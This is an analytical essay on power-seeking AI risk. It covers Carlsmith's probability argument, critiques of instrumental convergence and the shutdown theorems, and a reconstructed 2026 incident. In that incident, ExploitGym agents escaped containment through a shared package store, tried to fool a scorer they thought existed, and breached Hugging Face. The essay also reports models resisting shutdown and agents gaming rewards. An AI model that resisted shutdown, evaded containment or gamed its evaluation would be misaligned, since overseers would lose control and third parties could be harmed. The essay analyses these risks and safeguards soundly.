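Alignment difficulty compares how hard it is to build a safe agent with how hard it is to build a dangerous one that somebody would still deploy, so it could be true even if alignment is quite feasible. The hospital agent that keeps a pharmacy stocked doesn't have to refrain from seeking power in every imaginable situation, only in those it will actually meet. And a dangerous agent contributes to the risk only if it looks good enough for somebody to deploy. Carlsmith thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that pretending to be aligned is a rather specific behaviour, since it requires a system to care about being deployed and to escape detection. However, a company may release a system it has doubts about because the system is very profitable or a rival is about to release one.

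A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller failures, known as *warning shots*, to come well before damage on that scale, so the power-seeking premise holds only if people respond to them badly. He gives the premise a 35 per cent chance of being false, partly for this reason and partly because companies and governments have strong motives to avoid such expensive mistakes. He worries about the number of developers, some of whom are much less careful than others.

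The disempowerment premise is that humanity then fails to contain the damage. Alarmed people might recall products, pass laws or ban some kinds of system, and Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Correction could still fail if capabilities rose too fast for anyone to learn from the failures, or if misaligned systems behaved well for years after release, until an open bid for power became worth the risk.

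### Where the weight lies

Halving the probability of any one of the six premises halves the overall probability, because the six are multiplied together. One premise matters more than another only if reasonable people could disagree more widely about its probability, or if someone can act to change it.

For example, raising the alignment difficulty premise from 10 to 90 per cent, with Carlsmith's other figures fixed, raises the total from about 1.3 to 11.6 per cent. Raising the catastrophe premise from 80 to 100 per cent raises the total only from about 4.3 to 5.4 per cent. Thorstad mentions serious arguments against the catastrophe premise, including that our descendants might suffer, or that whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. But even if these arguments persuaded someone to cut the premise to 50 per cent, the total would still be 2.7 per cent.

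Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, asked outside reviewers for their own figures, and twelve of the reviews are public. Half of these reviewers put the overall risk at 2 per cent or less, and the other half put it at 3.5 per cent or more. The table shows the figures from six of the reviews, in per cent.

| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
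|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

The highest figure came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he agreed that the risk is at least 5 per cent but called that number much too low. He used only three stages: 85 per cent that people can build such systems by 2070, 95 per cent that aligning them is comparatively hard, and 95 per cent that catastrophe follows. Together these give about 77 per cent, which he treated as a minimum.

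Carlsmith's total is some 230,000 times Thorstad's. Because each total is a product, we can split that ratio by premise. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 400 and disempowerment a factor of 80, which together make 32,000. The other four premises contribute a factor of only about seven. Carlsmith and Thorstad would therefore do more to settle their disagreement by discussing alignment difficulty and disempowerment than by discussing whether companies will have strong incentives to build agents, on which they differ fourfold.

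Excluding Thorstad, who is an outlier, changes the pattern. The other reviewers' estimates ranged from 10 to at least 90 per cent for possibility and from 10 to 95 per cent for power-seeking, both proportionally wider than the spread over alignment difficulty. Time will probably settle the question of possibility, whatever anyone argues. Someone who already regards it as certain and accepts Carlsmith's other figures should put the total probability at 7.9 per cent.

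A premise can also matter more than its probability suggests if it rests on the same claim as another premise. Thorstad points out that defenders of the argument use instrumental convergence twice, first to argue that misaligned systems will seek power, and again to argue that alignment is hard because power would have some value for almost any useful goal. A reader who came to doubt instrumental convergence, which is disputed, might lower the probability of alignment difficulty from 40 to 10 per cent and that of power-seeking from 65 to 20 per cent. The combined probability would then fall to 0.4 per cent, a thirteenth of what it was.

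People also differ in what evidence would change their minds. In one structured exercise with worried and sceptical forecasters, the worried group's most important open questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Progress on one group's questions would often not have changed the other group's views.

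### Which layer acts on which premise

The protections described earlier bear mostly on the three premises in the middle.

| Layer | Premises it can lower | How |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Alignment difficulty, power-seeking | Makes it easier to build useful systems without unintended aims |
| Evaluation | Alignment difficulty | Exposes a dangerous system, so that it no longer looks attractive to deploy |
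| Containment and blocking safeguards | Power-seeking | Keep a system out of situations where a bid for power could do great damage |
| Monitoring | Power-seeking, disempowerment | Catches attempts while they are still small |
| Response | Disempowerment | Shuts down and corrects systems that have already done harm |

No layer affects the possibility or catastrophe premises. Protections might strengthen the incentives to deploy agents, since a hospital will more readily buy one that comes with a monitor and an off switch. The table's categories also overlap. On Carlsmith's account, whether a system seeks power depends on its objectives, capabilities and circumstances, and the circumstances include monitoring. An agent that expects a monitor to catch it may never seek power, in which case monitoring has lowered alignment difficulty. An analyst who counts that benefit under alignment difficulty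 must not count it again under power-seeking.

Suppose that better monitoring and a faster response halve the probability of the disempowerment premise, from 40 to 20 per cent. The total falls to about 2.6 per cent, which is still 2,600 times the example bound of 1 in 100,000 from the previous section. To reach that bound through this premise alone, the protections would have to reduce its probability to about 1 in 13,000. Halving the probabilities of all three middle premises would leave a total of 0.6 per cent, if the improvements did not depend on one another's success.

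The developer would also have to show that the halving was real. It can time how quickly its staff stop a runaway training job, but it can't run trials of how often a trillion-dollar failure turns into the loss of human control. Anyone who cites a shorter stopping time as evidence about the premise is relying mostly on judgement to link the two.

Carlsmith's premises also concern all developers' systems. If one careful company halves the risk from its own agents and its rivals change nothing, the total risk falls by less than half, and perhaps by very little if the danger comes mainly from the least careful developers. So a company could have a good case that its own system is safe while the world remains about as exposed as before.

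### Does a long chain bias the answer?

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44 per cent, but he put the overall risk at 65 per cent, partly because he distrusted multiplying long series of probabilities. Soares shares this distrust. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the error they have in mind the *multiple stage fallacy*.

Carlsmith distinguishes several ways in which multiplying the probabilities of premises can understate the risk. People may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had already come true. If misaligned systems had just done a trillion dollars of damage, much that now seems far-fetched would be in the news, and disempowerment should seem more likely than it does now. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If someone never assigns a premise more than 90 per cent, six premises cap the conclusion at 53 per cent and twelve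 cap it at 28, even though splitting an argument into more steps does not change the actual risk. Finally, the conclusion can be true while a premise is false, as when a laboratory builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this last point. He treats his product as a lower bound on the risk he is describing, and would add a percentage point or two to cover the cases it misses.

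His answer to the rest is that a short argument has its own bias, because it hides how many things have to happen, and some outcomes do require many steps. As a check, he compressed the argument to three premises, with credences of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He also reversed it, making each premise a claim that things would go well, and got about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. These results are weaker support than they look, because the same person produced all the versions after months of thinking in terms of the original six premises. He concedes that the exercise probably does little to remove the bias.

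Soares objects to more than the number of steps. He thinks humanity survives only if many things go right, so the probabilities to multiply are those of the steps needed for survival. If survival required five successes, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, its probability would be 33 per cent. Lifland similarly thought that people give lower estimates of catastrophe when they ask how it might come about instead of how the world might reach a state in which it was very unlikely. Both are right that this choice matters, but it does not establish how many successes survival requires.

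### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) also starts from survival. It reduces the argument for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each way a premise could fail is a "survival story". The paper treats the four main stories as slices of Swiss cheese, where humanity survives if any one slice holds.

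In a *technical plateau*, nobody ever builds such systems because the science is too hard. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because AI might help to improve AI, and because AI may not need to be superhuman to be dangerous. Millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons could be enough. They grant that current methods may run short of data or fail to produce real planning, but think these limits matter more for the coming decades than for the coming millennia.

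In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the dangerous research. A ban would be hard to achieve because there is little agreement that the danger is real, the rewards of continuing are great, and anyone who stops alone cedes the research to rivals. A ban may be most likely after an accident that is big enough to frighten people, that AI clearly caused, and that no small correction would have prevented. The airship industry never recovered from the *Hindenburg* disaster, but no country has banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

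The *alignment* story requires only that AI systems have no wish to destroy humanity, so indifference would be enough. But companies will want AI workers that advance one group of people's interests against another's, and systems with quite different goals may still compete with humans for resources or resist human control. Indifference also might not last, because a laboratory whose AI left for outer space would go back to building one it could use.

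In the *oversight* story, misaligned systems exist but people always detect and disable the dangerous ones. This is closest to what developers mean by monitoring and response, and Cappelen and colleagues are especially pessimistic about it. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human reviewer or a switch, and small risks add up. If oversight had a constant 0.1 per cent chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of a fatal failure would be about 4 per cent by 2070 but 95 per cent over three thousand years. AI could help to improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to outpace them from time to time, and over a long enough period one of those lapses may be fatal.

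To combine the stories, take the probability that each one succeeds if those before it have failed, and call these t, c, a and o, for technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

If each of the four stories has a 50 per cent chance, the probability of doom is 6.25 per cent. A pessimist who gives each story 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent, and an optimist who gives each 90 per cent gets 1 in 10,000. Someone who thinks alignment is the best hope, and assigns the stories 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent in order, gets 21.6 per cent. Someone who puts every story between 5 and 25 per cent gets a range of 32 to 81 per cent. The paper gives the lower figure as 24 per cent, which is an arithmetic error.

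Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent, because avoiding that conclusion takes so much confidence. If the two plateaus together have an 80 per cent chance of saving us, alignment and oversight must together have more than a 75 per cent chance to keep doom below 5 per cent. That is correct, but some sceptics have that confidence. A reader who thinks that AI systems have no tendency to seek power could put alignment at 99 per cent, leave the other stories at 50, and get a risk of about 0.1 per cent. The formula also multiplies the probabilities of four failures, so a person who dislikes extreme probabilities could lower the result by adding a fifth story, just as with Carlsmith's premises.

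*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes a different starting point, where a decision maker assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asks what might prevent this. This usefully requires optimists to say which story of survival they believe, since someone who says "it will probably be fine" may be relying on a ban that nobody is negotiating. But the assumption still needs an argument. Rory Svarc, defending the alignment story, objected that the paper had not shown why powerful systems would enter into destructive conflict with people. In response, Cappelen and colleagues doubted that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself, and noted that over thousands of years even nation-states might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

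That reply depends heavily on the long horizon, which also makes the paper's figures hard to compare with Carlsmith's, since his stop at 2070. The two sets of figures also cover different outcomes. If AI systems permanently took over world government but left people free in their private lives, Carlsmith would call it disempowerment, whereas Cappelen and colleagues would say humanity had survived.

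One of their stories can also make another less likely. They imagine an AI in 2030 that is able to destroy a small city. A safety measure stops it, so there is no disaster to prompt public demand for a ban, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that developers should let accidents happen, since preventing one would certainly spare its victims and may barely change the odds of a ban. Instead, they want some safety researchers to work on making sure that the accidents and near misses that do occur lead to restrictions on dangerous research.

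## Whether AI systems would seek power by default

Two of Carlsmith's premises depend on the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. Bostrom predicted that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources, and later writers added power. Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*.

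Together the two theses seem to allow a prediction about a system whose goals nobody knows. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such systems to drivers, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel wherever they are going. On this view, a machine with strange goals would be dangerous even if it had no wish to harm people, because it would be indifferent to them.

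### Wanting money and robbing banks

Thorstad separates the two claims in Bostrom's statement and adds a third, much stronger one. The last column of the table applies each claim to people and money.

| Claim | What it asserts | The same claim about money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. | Money would help most people get what they want. |
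| Goal pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. | Most people try to earn money. |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. | Most people would do anything at all for money. |

Only catastrophic goal pursuit supports the conclusion that humanity would lose control of its future. A pharmacy agent that accepted extra computing time whenever its operators offered it would fit the goal pursuit claim without harming anyone. Thorstad happily accepts a monthly salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and most would find it unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

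In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes a similar point without appealing to scruples. A billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to go after it, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Some people have suggested to him that a superintelligence would have to give up little to gain power. He answers that something is a sacrifice only if the agent doesn't want it, so the suggestion assumes something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because greater ability makes a bid for power quicker and more likely to succeed, whatever the agent wants. A very capable system would therefore have fewer of Gallow's reasons to hold back.

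Cappelen and colleagues make the same point about countries. A state can seek power without destroying its competitors, perhaps because it cares somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. In each case, the agent cares about something besides power and the goals that power would serve. If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone would not give an AI system such concerns, so they would have to come from its training.

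Some critics think that even goal realisation needs more support. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, for instance making it more probable. Thorstad does not dispute goal realisation and focuses on the step from it to catastrophe.

### Misaligned, but how badly?

The informal argument for that step is that people will deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity.

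One source of misalignment is a mis-specified reward, which can lead to reward hacking because it is only a proxy for what the developers want. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game and rewarded for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles instead of finishing the race, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points. A health-care screening system deployed in 2019 caused harm in a similar way. It used the predicted cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients' care, it rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

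A goal can also generalise wrongly. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. When researchers put it in an environment full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Wrong goals may stay hidden, especially if the system is deceptively aligned.

Thorstad accepts all this but denies that it is enough. A system that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. Catastrophe requires an agent that gives far too little weight to the loss of human control, or values another goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh that loss. Neither appears in the examples, many of which come from very simple systems.

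Hadshar's review partly supports him. It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit mis-specified rewards, but no case that came near catastrophe. All the examples of wrongly generalised goals came from demonstrations, some of them crude. One agent, trained only on mazes with the cheese in the top right-hand corner, later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. A system with a badly wrong goal may also be incompetent at its job, and then nobody is likely to deploy it. However, Hadshar also reports an experiment in which more capable agents, given mis-specified rewards, strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes quite suddenly. We therefore can't rely on capability alone to fix the problem.

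### Knowing what is right and doing it

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad thinks language models have made this kind of story much less plausible, because they understand a good deal about morality. He gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused, explaining that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

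This is good evidence against the fear that a powerful machine would take its instructions too literally to see what was wrong with the plan, but weak evidence about what a system would do. An accountant who embezzles usually knows that embezzlement is wrong and could explain why. Hadshar warns that when language models express a willingness to seek power, they may only be echoing their training text. The same caution applies when they express horror at the idea. A deceptively aligned system would also have given Thorstad the same answer.

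In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a companion paper, Thorstad (2026) discusses an experiment in which models did not always follow instructions. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. Even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, xAI's Grok 4 avoided it in 72 per cent of runs, although OpenAI's GPT-5 never did. Thorstad replies that nothing harmful was at stake and that one model accounted for most of the resistance. A team at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the request had been made. So confusion probably accounts for much of the result. But if a small change in wording can alter what a model does, its answer to a hypothetical question about cancer is a poor guide to how it will act as an agent.

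### A theorem about keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to replace informal arguments with proofs. Most of the later proofs build on one by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states, and its actions determine which state comes next. A *reward function* assigns each state the reward the agent receives there, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. In this sense, money increases a person's power and physical restraint reduces it.

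In a small example that Thorstad adapts from their paper, the agent can go into a room on the left, go into a room on the right, or shut down permanently. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then gives an average reward of 1/2 per step, while the right-hand room gives an average of 2/3 because the agent can settle in the better of its two states. The left-hand room falls in between because the agent can stay in only one of its two states and has to leave the other before returning to it.

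A simpler example without the left-hand room shows what "most reward functions" means. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two states on the right in six ways, and a sufficiently patient agent will head for whichever state has the 3. Shutdown has the 3 in only two of the six cases, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. If there were 99 states on the right, the agent would choose shutdown in 1 per cent of cases.

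The theorem generalises this reasoning. Suppose that the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, once we rename the states, and that no third action leads to either set. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. Designers usually model shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave, so most reassignments favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of the kind they study would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

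Optimal behaviour is a strong assumption, because trained agents may not be even approximately optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli therefore extended the result to other ways of making decisions.

### Dreamland and other objections

Thorstad objects that a result about shutdown supports the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe needs a reason to think that agents would try to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people failed to stop an agent that already had such a plan, but not why it had the plan. And power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want in order to save whales. The objection succeeds, since nobody has derived the conjecture about resources from the theorem. But if a developer's emergency response is to switch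 systems off, that layer would still be weaker against a system that resisted shutdown for any reason.

His most inventive objection replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move from any state to any other, but it only runs a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than either room, so by the theorem's logic most relabellings favour entering it. With 98 dream states and two states in a room, a patient agent would choose Dreamland under 98 per cent of relabellings.

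Defenders of the theorem might accept this, but then offering every agent a Dreamland would be an easy remedy for power-seeking. More plausibly, they might say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between dream states and would treat the whole network much like shutdown. In that case, we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states, which the original argument relied on.

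Dreamland shows that the theorem's prediction depends on how we divide the world into states, though not that Dreamland would contain a real system. Defenders of the theorem could specify that goals concern the world outside the machine, so that all the dreams count as one outcome and shutdown is again a single option against many. That is reasonable for agents that companies train to do useful work in the world. But it is an assumption about what agents want, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need very few such assumptions.

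Thorstad also argues that we can learn little from relabellings about how an agent will behave, because an agent acts on the values it actually has. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, he becomes a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to his options, most relabellings favour some crime. That does not make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random.

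In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proposed a link between relabellings and training by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the situations it meets during training. Thorstad replies that on this assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have at most an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone. Real models learn general features of situations, such as whether an act is theft, and apply them to new cases.

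He is right that a lottery is a bad model of training, but training can also go wrong systematically. The chest-opening agent learned to value keys because keys had always come before success. An agent that trains on thousands of long tasks might learn to value access and continued operation for the same reason. We need evidence about training to know whether this happens.

### Dogs, buttons and requests to stop

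In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a result about shutdown that does not depend on counting reward functions. He considered an agent that can prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome it expects when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of its effects.

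Thorstad responds that a request to shut down changes an agent's situation, much as his dog will drop something it wants to eat when told to. The request suggests that people foresee something bad, which gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that values respecting people's wishes would also care whether it had ignored a request, so Thornley's assumption about tampering would be false of it. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what we want, but Thorstad thinks that sometimes failing to do what we want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

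All this works only for an agent that already cares about people or outcomes that matter to them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues from the goal alone that if a goal takes time to achieve, an agent shut down before then will achieve less of it. This follows logically, so the argument doesn't depend on a statistical tendency towards survival. It gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, but the strength of that reason depends on what else the agent values.

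Whether AI systems would seek power by default affects how much performance developers should give up for safety. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs of a simple game, so that they would gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that such agents would choose short and long runs equally often even if a long run earned 100 coins and a short one earned 1. They would average about 50 coins, half of what an ordinary agent could collect. That is a lot of performance to give up if systems have little tendency to resist shutdown, but it might be well worth giving up if their tendency to resist is strong.

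### What a random agent would choose

Gallow looks for what truth remains in Bostrom's thesis. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and uses standard decision theory to ask what she would probably do. Whether hoarding resources is rational for Sia depends on what she desires. If her only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

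Gallow counts an act as convergent if Sia, given *n* options, has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing it, even if she is still unlikely to do so. He finds that she would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no reason to think she would probably promote her own survival, improve her thinking, develop technology or acquire resources.

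The bias towards later choices may seem to support the case for power-seeking. A driver with random wishes might be equally likely to prefer any particular journey, but if 99 journeys in 100 start at the petrol station, the driver will probably start there. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow agreed that an early act which opens up more choices belongs to more of the possible plans. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he did not know which bias would be stronger in a given decision. Disempowering humanity might even reduce Sia's options, since it could leave Sia with fewer agents to interact with. The bias towards preserving desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

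Gallow suggested that critics challenge his random draw of goals and propose a better one. No company picks a system's goals at random, so his results describe what we could expect if we knew nothing about training. Knowing how a system is trained might make power-seeking look more or less likely.

### A partial defence of Bostrom

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that there is something importantly right in the idea of convergence. His agent moves through a finite series of choices and chance events to one of at least three outcomes, and always maximises its expected utility. Its utility function is random, subject to three conditions:

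- *Symmetry*: swapping utilities between outcomes makes a function neither more nor less likely.
- *Regularity*: no region of possible utility functions has zero probability.
- *Non-uniformity*: the chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

Tarsney uses *lottery* to mean a set of probabilities for the outcomes. A position gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available, and he examines four meanings of "wider".

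| Position A gives more power than position B if ... | A random agent is ... |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | more likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range, so that A allows improvement in every direction | almost certain to choose A |
| A offers all of B's lotteries, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | at least as likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range once we relabel the outcomes | more likely to choose A |

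The result in the first row holds because an agent at A can do everything it could have done at B, so it never does worse, and under some utility functions it does better. Survival usually fits this pattern, since a surviving agent can normally produce the same results as a destroyed one by doing nothing. In the case described in the second row, an agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain the greater power of position A.

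Real choices are rarely so simple, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest prefers the first position, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it only an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose unless we know more about how its goals arose.

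This difficulty disappears for absolute power. If an agent could bring about any outcome, no other position could serve its goals better, whatever they were. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless their alternatives are already very good or the drawbacks of seeking power are very large. It may predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. If he is right, protections that keep near-absolute power out of reach also make seeking it less rational.

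Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to come at other people's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer to one another, Tarsney thinks it plausible that one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and says their values might predictably make them disinclined to seek power.

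### Who has to show what

Tarsney calls Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments "primarily negative". Gallow and Thorstad find a lack of support for the claim that AI systems would seek power, but they don't offer a comprehensive argument that the claim is false. Tarsney was responding to Thorstad's earlier work, including *What power seeking theorems do not show*, but the description also fits the June 2026 paper, which seems to have drawn no published reply so far.

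That may be enough for Thorstad's purposes. He is addressing people who want governments and donors to give existential risk great attention, and he can fairly ask them for a correspondingly strong argument. But a developer who calls its system safe is making a different claim and needs evidence for it. Hadshar concluded in 2023 that the evidence made it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

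People can fairly presume that a kettle won't seize power, because they understand kettles and have used them for a very long time. They have much less experience with systems that make long plans.

The developer could offer evidence that its training produces systems with no tendency to seek power, or it could build protections that would work even against a system that had such a tendency. The stronger that evidence, the less reliable the protections need to be. Suppose the developer wants to keep the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking below 1 in 100,000. If there is a 50 per cent chance that its system would seek power, the protections may fail against such a system no more than once in 50,000 cases. If the developer could justify 99 per cent confidence that the system would not seek power, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Thorstad's objections can't justify that confidence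 by themselves, because a flaw in the argument for power-seeking isn't evidence of what a particular system learned in training.

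## What AI systems have done so far

In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of an AI system that had sought power because of a misaligned goal, and called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI. Several said that observed behaviour was only a small part of their reason for worrying, and one suggested that there was so little to observe because systems at the time did not pursue goals consistently enough to show real power-seeking.

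That explanation is convenient, because it makes an absence of evidence look like a success for the theory. But it also commits its defenders to a prediction: examples should appear once systems can work towards a goal for days at a time. By 2026 some could, and several incidents that year bear on the prediction. Four questions help in judging each of them:

- Was the behaviour unintended?
- Did it extend the system's access or resources?
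- Did the system want power for anything beyond its task?
- Did one of the protections stop it?

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

On the night of 7 July 2026, OpenAI began a run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. It intended the agents to work alone and without the internet, though they could fetch software packages from an internal store. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. About 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

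Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw in question could not be used to break in. The test's creators say 30 to 40 per cent were impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Late on 8 July, an agent with one of the impossible tasks found it could leave short messages in the package store and asked any other agents for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there.

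Two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they tried to fool the scorer. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have got full marks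 by submitting the flags they already had.

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent extracted private data from the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in all. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of gaining access to the first worker, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

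At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why but suspects an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### What failed and what was switched off

Containment failed first. The agents were not supposed to reach one another or the internet, but they could reach both through the package store they all shared.

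Monitoring had produced warnings for weeks. In May, agents in ordinary training runs began leaving notes for one another in the store. By 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store out of service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, closed the holes it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not understood what the message board meant. This history supports the view in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security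 advisory firm IANS.

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The important alarm came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. In one run, a different internal model had regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in the store. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

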